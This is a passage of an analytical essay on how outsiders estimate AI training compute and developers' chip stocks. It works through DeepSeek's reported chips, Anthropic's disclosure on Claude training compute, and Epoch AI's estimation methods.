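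A large speedup in one part of the model has a smaller effect on the whole run. Suppose expert layers took half of V4-Pro's training time and new software made them 1.5 times as fast. The run would then take 83% as long, utilization would rise from 35% to 42%, and the number of GB200s for a 75-day run would drop from 1,700 to about 1,400. Narrow experts would have the opposite effect, because chips are less efficient at small multiplications.

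A report that describes many efficiency measures is a reason to lower the estimated size of the cluster that trained that particular model. The developer may still own many chips, since developers can also use the saved compute to train a larger model or to train on more tokens.

### Guessing the size of closed models

For a closed model, outsiders usually don't know the number of active parameters or the number of tokens. They have to guess both from the model's price, speed or capability.

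The price of a token has to cover the cost of computing it, which depends on the number of active parameters. Suppose a developer charges $5 per million input tokens and keeps 75% as margin, so computing a million tokens costs $1.25. If the developer rents H100s at $2 an hour, each chip must process 1.6 million tokens an hour. At 40% of its BF16 peak, an H100 performs 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, or about 890 billion per token. Running a model takes two operations per active parameter for each token, so the model would have about 445 billion active parameters.

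These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. With a margin of 50% instead of 75%, the same price would imply 890 billion active parameters. Developers often train larger models on more text, so outsiders tend to assume a fixed number of tokens per parameter. An error that doubles the parameter estimate then also doubles the token estimate, which quadruples the estimate of training compute.

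The speed at which a model generates text puts an upper limit on its active parameters, because the chips have to read them from memory to generate each token. Eight H100s can read a combined 26.8 TB per second. If they generate 50 tokens per second for a user, one token at a time, they can read at most 536 GB per token, which is 536 billion parameters at eight bits each. The actual limit may be higher, because the developer may use more or faster chips, or generate several tokens each time the chips read the weights, as DeepSeek does with an extra module that predicts additional tokens.

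Epoch AI uses a more systematic method to estimate a closed model's training compute from its capability. It collects benchmark scores for models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to find how much compute would typically produce the closed model's scores. Because training methods improve, a newer model can reach a given score with less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but outsiders often can't tell how efficiently a closed model was trained.

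Capability scores can be a poor guide to pretraining, even among models from one company. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Their losses range from 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876, which suggests a larger or better pretraining run, but it scores only 137. Estimating pretraining compute from these scores would rank GPT-4.5 below o3, which is probably the wrong order.

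### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates.

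An upper limit of 10^26 FLOP still allows for very large clusters, such as about 45,000 H100s or 18,000 GB200s running for 75 days at 35% utilization. Some of the models used considerably less, and a few may have used more, since the limit applies only to "most" of them.

The disclosure led at least one forecaster, Vladimir Nesov, to revise his estimate. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he explained that he had expected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models to have about 650 billion active parameters. He had also assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. The first formula then gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations.

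Nesov's estimate of training compute fell by a factor of four, but his estimate of the cluster only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. This is because he now thinks Anthropic trained in BF16 rather than FP8, and an H100 is half as fast in BF16. To keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's prices and margins, he also had to lower the utilization he assumed for the chips serving it from 60–70% to about 40%, so the price is compatible with either size, depending on the utilization assumed.

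It is unclear how far this correction applies to other developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it can't see their training data. If Anthropic does train more efficiently, the same methods might overestimate Claude's training compute more than other models'.

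Estimates can also differ because they count different things. Epoch AI includes the compute that went into any earlier model on which a developer built. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both probably continue training from earlier versions. If so, counting only the new training would give a lower figure than Epoch AI's for the same model. As backslashN notes, Anthropic's figure includes post-training, which the formula with the 6 leaves out.

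Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three confidence grades. The true value is meant to fall within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate 90% of the time, within a factor of 10 for "Likely" and within a factor of about 31 for "Speculative". An estimate can still be Confident if only the utilization is missing, as it would have been for V3. Estimates that rely almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually Speculative, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example.

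A Speculative estimate of 10^26 operations would cover a range from 3 × 10^24, about what DeepSeek used for V3, to 3 × 10^27. Nesov's revision by a factor of four fits easily within a range that wide. But each grade describes a single estimate, and Kaplan's statement suggests that outsiders' errors for Claude were mostly in the same direction. Averaging several outside estimates would not remove an error they share.

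## From one run to the developer's whole stock of chips

A training run sets a minimum for the developer's stock of chips but no maximum. A company that trained a model on 2,000 chips had access to at least that many at the time. It may have had another 20,000 that were running experiments, generating training data, serving users or sitting idle, and the model's design would look the same either way.

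The other uses often take much more computing than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million, or 7% of the total, went to the final training runs of models it released. Chips can also sit idle for months before anyone installs them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that only about 69% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 was running.

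### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and the claim of 50,000

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The German technology site Heise recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The two figures seemed to conflict, and many people concluded that DeepSeek had lied about V3.

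In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, but stressed that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives SemiAnalysis's H20 figure as 30,000 and adds 10,000 older A100s. Heise suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

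An H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic rate, so 30,000 H20s are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s. The 50,000 Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis estimated therefore come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half the number Wang claimed.

V3's training run is compatible with all of these figures. In a year, 2,048 chips provide 17.9 million chip-hours, so the run would have used about 16% of their time, or 0.6% of the time of 50,000 chips. Neither percentage is implausible, and DeepSeek's account of the run could be accurate even if the company had about 25 times as many chips as the run used.

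A company with 50,000 chips might have several reasons to train its best model on only 4% of them. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek's chips were in several locations and that it shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which also used them for trading. Only the H800s and H100s were well suited to a large training run. And 4% isn't unusual for a company with other uses for its chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had the equivalent of roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100s at the end of that year. The run used 2–3% of that number, though Meta had fewer chips at the time.

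The evidence for SemiAnalysis's estimate is hard to check because, according to CSIS, it came from anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis also estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, but that is roughly the expected cost of 60,000 chips, so it probably isn't independent evidence of the number of chips. Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek advertised access to tens of thousands of GPUs in its job postings. This supports a large stock, although recruiters have a reason to exaggerate and DeepSeek could have been counting the A100s.

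The 10,000 H100s are the most doubtful part, because DeepSeek would have needed smugglers or other unofficial channels to get them. CSIS's industry sources said large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024, so a purchase of this size was possible.

### DeepSeek's serving fleet

DeepSeek later disclosed how many chips it used to serve V3 and its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reposted the company's figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. The service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight H800s, so the service used 2,224 chips at its peak and about 1,800 on average.

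These 2,224 chips may include some or all of the 2,048 that trained V3, so adding the two figures doesn't give a reliable minimum of 4,272. DeepSeek had finished training V3 by December 2024, and the same chips could have been serving users by February. DeepSeek also reassigned some servers to research and training every night, when fewer people used the service. The gap between peak and average use is equivalent to about 410 chips working full time on something else.

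The safe minimum from the two disclosures is therefore the larger number, 2,224. An outsider could add the two numbers only with evidence that DeepSeek used both groups of chips at the same time and that no chip belonged to both.

DeepSeek probably had more H800s than the 278 servers of them in the disclosure, although one sentence could suggest that was all it had. As Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* words it, DeepSeek deploys its service "across all nodes during peak daytime hours", where a node is a server. "All nodes" more likely means all the servers assigned to this system than every H800 server DeepSeek had, since otherwise its researchers would have had no H800s to work with at the busiest times of day. Either way, the sentence doesn't cover H20s, A100s or any other type of chip.

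Minimums for different chip types are easier to combine because no chip can be counted twice. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the export controls. If High-Flyer kept them, it and DeepSeek together had at least 12,000 chips in early 2025. An A100 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic rate, so the combined stock was equivalent to roughly 5,400 H100s.

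### Does a thrifty design mean a small stock?

Companies with large stocks of chips routinely economize, so V3's link-saving design and low training cost are not good evidence that DeepSeek had few chips. They persuaded many people who assumed that a company with plenty of chips would not bother to save so much computation.

Anthropic had far more chips than the compute used to train most of its models might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that it was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 35% utilization, that stock could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

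A developer's training runs can shrink while its stock of chips grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and its computing capacity roughly tripled that year, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power.

A developer with many chips still has good reasons to make training cheaper. CSIS quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies put such savings into training smarter models. They can also use the freed chips for experiments. CSIS notes that High-Flyer was already obsessed with efficient computing before the export controls, because its trading depended on it.

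Efficient designs also take many experiments to develop. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and tests of individual design choices. Patel and colleagues say that latent attention alone took several months and a lot of GPU time to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. A report that describes many original efficiency improvements is therefore some evidence that the developer had more computing power than the final run used, though a developer that copied the same ideas would have needed much less.

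There is better evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it had. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the problem and that money never had been. In early 2025 the company suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. CSIS considers a lack of serving capacity a far more likely cause than the cyberattacks DeepSeek blamed.

Even so, a shortage doesn't show how many chips a company has, because it depends partly on how much the company wants to do. OpenAI also had to limit the use of GPT-4.5 for lack of GPUs, though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

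### Turning a training run into a range

An outsider can estimate the stock by assuming that the developer divides its computing power among different uses in the same way as other companies. The most useful data come from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs:

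| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The denominators for MiniMax and Zhipu come from their IPO filings. The cost of the final runs is less certain because Denain and Wu had to assume the utilization and the price per chip-hour. MiniMax's share also depends on a rough estimate for its video models. Excluding those models lowers the share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

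The authors caution that these are shares of spending, and that experiments usually get less arithmetic out of each chip than final runs do. This is a problem for estimating total operations but matters less for counting chips, because a company pays for a rented chip by the hour, however busy the chip is.

For V3, the calculation starts with 2.788 million chip-hours and divides them by the share of all chip-hours that V3's final run might represent. Dividing the result by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average number of chips. A fast-growing company will have more chips than that average by the end of the year.

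| Input | Value for a small stock | Value for a large stock |
|---|---|---|
| V3's share of the chip-hours in all final runs that year | 100% | 50% |
| Final runs' share of R&D compute | 22.6% | 9.6% |
| R&D's share of all compute | 74% | 50% |
| Year-end stock compared with the year's average | 1.0 times | 1.65 times |
| Resulting stock (H800s) | 1,900 | 22,000 |

The first row is a guess, because DeepSeek released other models around the same time. The third row uses OpenAI's split between research and serving in 2024 and 2025. In the last row, 1.65 is the ratio of the year-end stock to the year's average if the stock triples at a steady rate over the year, roughly as OpenAI's power capacity did in 2024.

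The highest result is more than 11 times the lowest, even though DeepSeek disclosed the exact chip-hours of the run. The lower end is useless because it is below the 2,224 chips that DeepSeek later disclosed. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 24,500 H100-equivalents is slightly above the upper end, but this is little reason to reject it, because it includes chips that High-Flyer used for trading, and a final-run share of 6.4% would raise the upper end to about 33,000. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s is harder to reconcile with this calculation, but three companies are too few to rule it out.

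If a developer does not disclose chip-hours, the error in estimating them widens this range further. If the run could have used half or twice the estimated chip-hours, the range would grow from a factor of 11 to a factor of more than 40.

### Evidence from outside the model

Company accounts can narrow the range. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing in a year. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the prices Denain and Wu assume, that would pay for 47 to 94 million chip-hours, or 5,400 to 10,700 H800s running all year. The upper figure is only twice the lower, though neither includes the chips that serve MiniMax's users. DeepSeek has published no comparable accounts.

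Electrical power is a good basis for estimating a large developer's stock of chips. OpenAI disclosed that it used an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so this would power 1.3 million of them. A GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would be equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes a mix of chips based on Nvidia's sales and estimates 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods use mostly different data.

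Buildings provide similar evidence when a company discloses nothing. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. But a building's size doesn't show which companies use the chips inside it.

Sales and import records are more useful for setting limits on a country's total stock of chips than for estimating one company's. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's legal imports in 2024 were easily large enough for DeepSeek to have bought 30,000 H20s, but 10,000 H100s would have been a large part of the smuggled supply, by Blablová and Rahman's estimate. Invoices also may not show where chips end up. CSIS notes that Singapore was the billing location for 18% of Nvidia's revenue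 in one year but the shipping destination for only 2%.

The number of users or tokens sets a minimum for the chips that serve a model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up such demand for the whole country, but its author has little confidence in the estimates for some categories, such as military and surveillance uses, because there is almost no public data on them. DeepSeek's chips are also harder to estimate this way because anyone can download its models, and many users run them on other companies' chips.

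### Rented chips

Counting the chips a developer owns can greatly understate the computing power it uses, because many developers of large models rent. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax rents all of its computing power for research and development, and Zhipu rents most of its.

Counting the chips a company owns can also overstate how many its AI laboratory uses. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. Some of the rest went to outside customers, including Anthropic. Counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's and then adding Anthropic's would therefore count some chips twice.

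When a developer rents chips abroad, they don't appear in its country's imports either. A count of chips in China would miss the Blackwell systems that Moonshot AI reportedly rented in foreign clouds. Patel and colleagues reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers, so it depended less on renting then.

Renting also limits how long a minimum remains valid. A company that rents 2,500 chips for a 75-day run may have none of them once the run ends, so the number in its technical report may no longer be a minimum for its stock by the time it publishes the model. It could also rent more at short notice, especially when supply is plentiful. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus.

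### Current estimates for Anthropic and DeepSeek

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. However, an Amazon campus in Indiana that was reportedly built for Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, so a total of over a million is plausible. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The estimate is also a year old, and Anthropic's stock of chips had grown almost sixfold during 2025.

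No one has published an equally careful estimate for DeepSeek. The table adds up the best available figures, with chips converted to the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic rate.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Press report on High-Flyer's purchases by 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis's sources; DeepSeek disclosed 2,224 |
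| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | SemiAnalysis's sources |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | SemiAnalysis's sources; some may have been on order |
| Blackwell | 3,000–4,000 | 7,300–9,700 | Traces in V4's weights and an assumed training time |
| Huawei Ascend | 16,000 | 9,000 | Liang's reported remarks to investors |
| Total | | about 45,000 | |

The Blackwell row adds DePue's estimates for V4-Flash and V4-Pro together because the traces in their weights point to two different kinds of chip. This assumes that DeepSeek had both kinds at the same time, though DeepSeek may have rented them. The table leaves out the several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips that The Information reported because they could already be included in these estimates. The Ascend row uses Liang's own conversion into Blackwell chips.

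The true total could easily be half or twice this estimate. More than half of the estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's January 2025 figure, and DeepSeek may since have bought other chips or retired old ones. But even 90,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 8% of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

DeepSeek's stock of chips could soon grow a lot. TechNode (2026) reported in September that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. At Huawei's stated FP8 rate, these would equal about 81,000 H100s. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips only to serve its models, so even a complete account of its next training run might not mention them.
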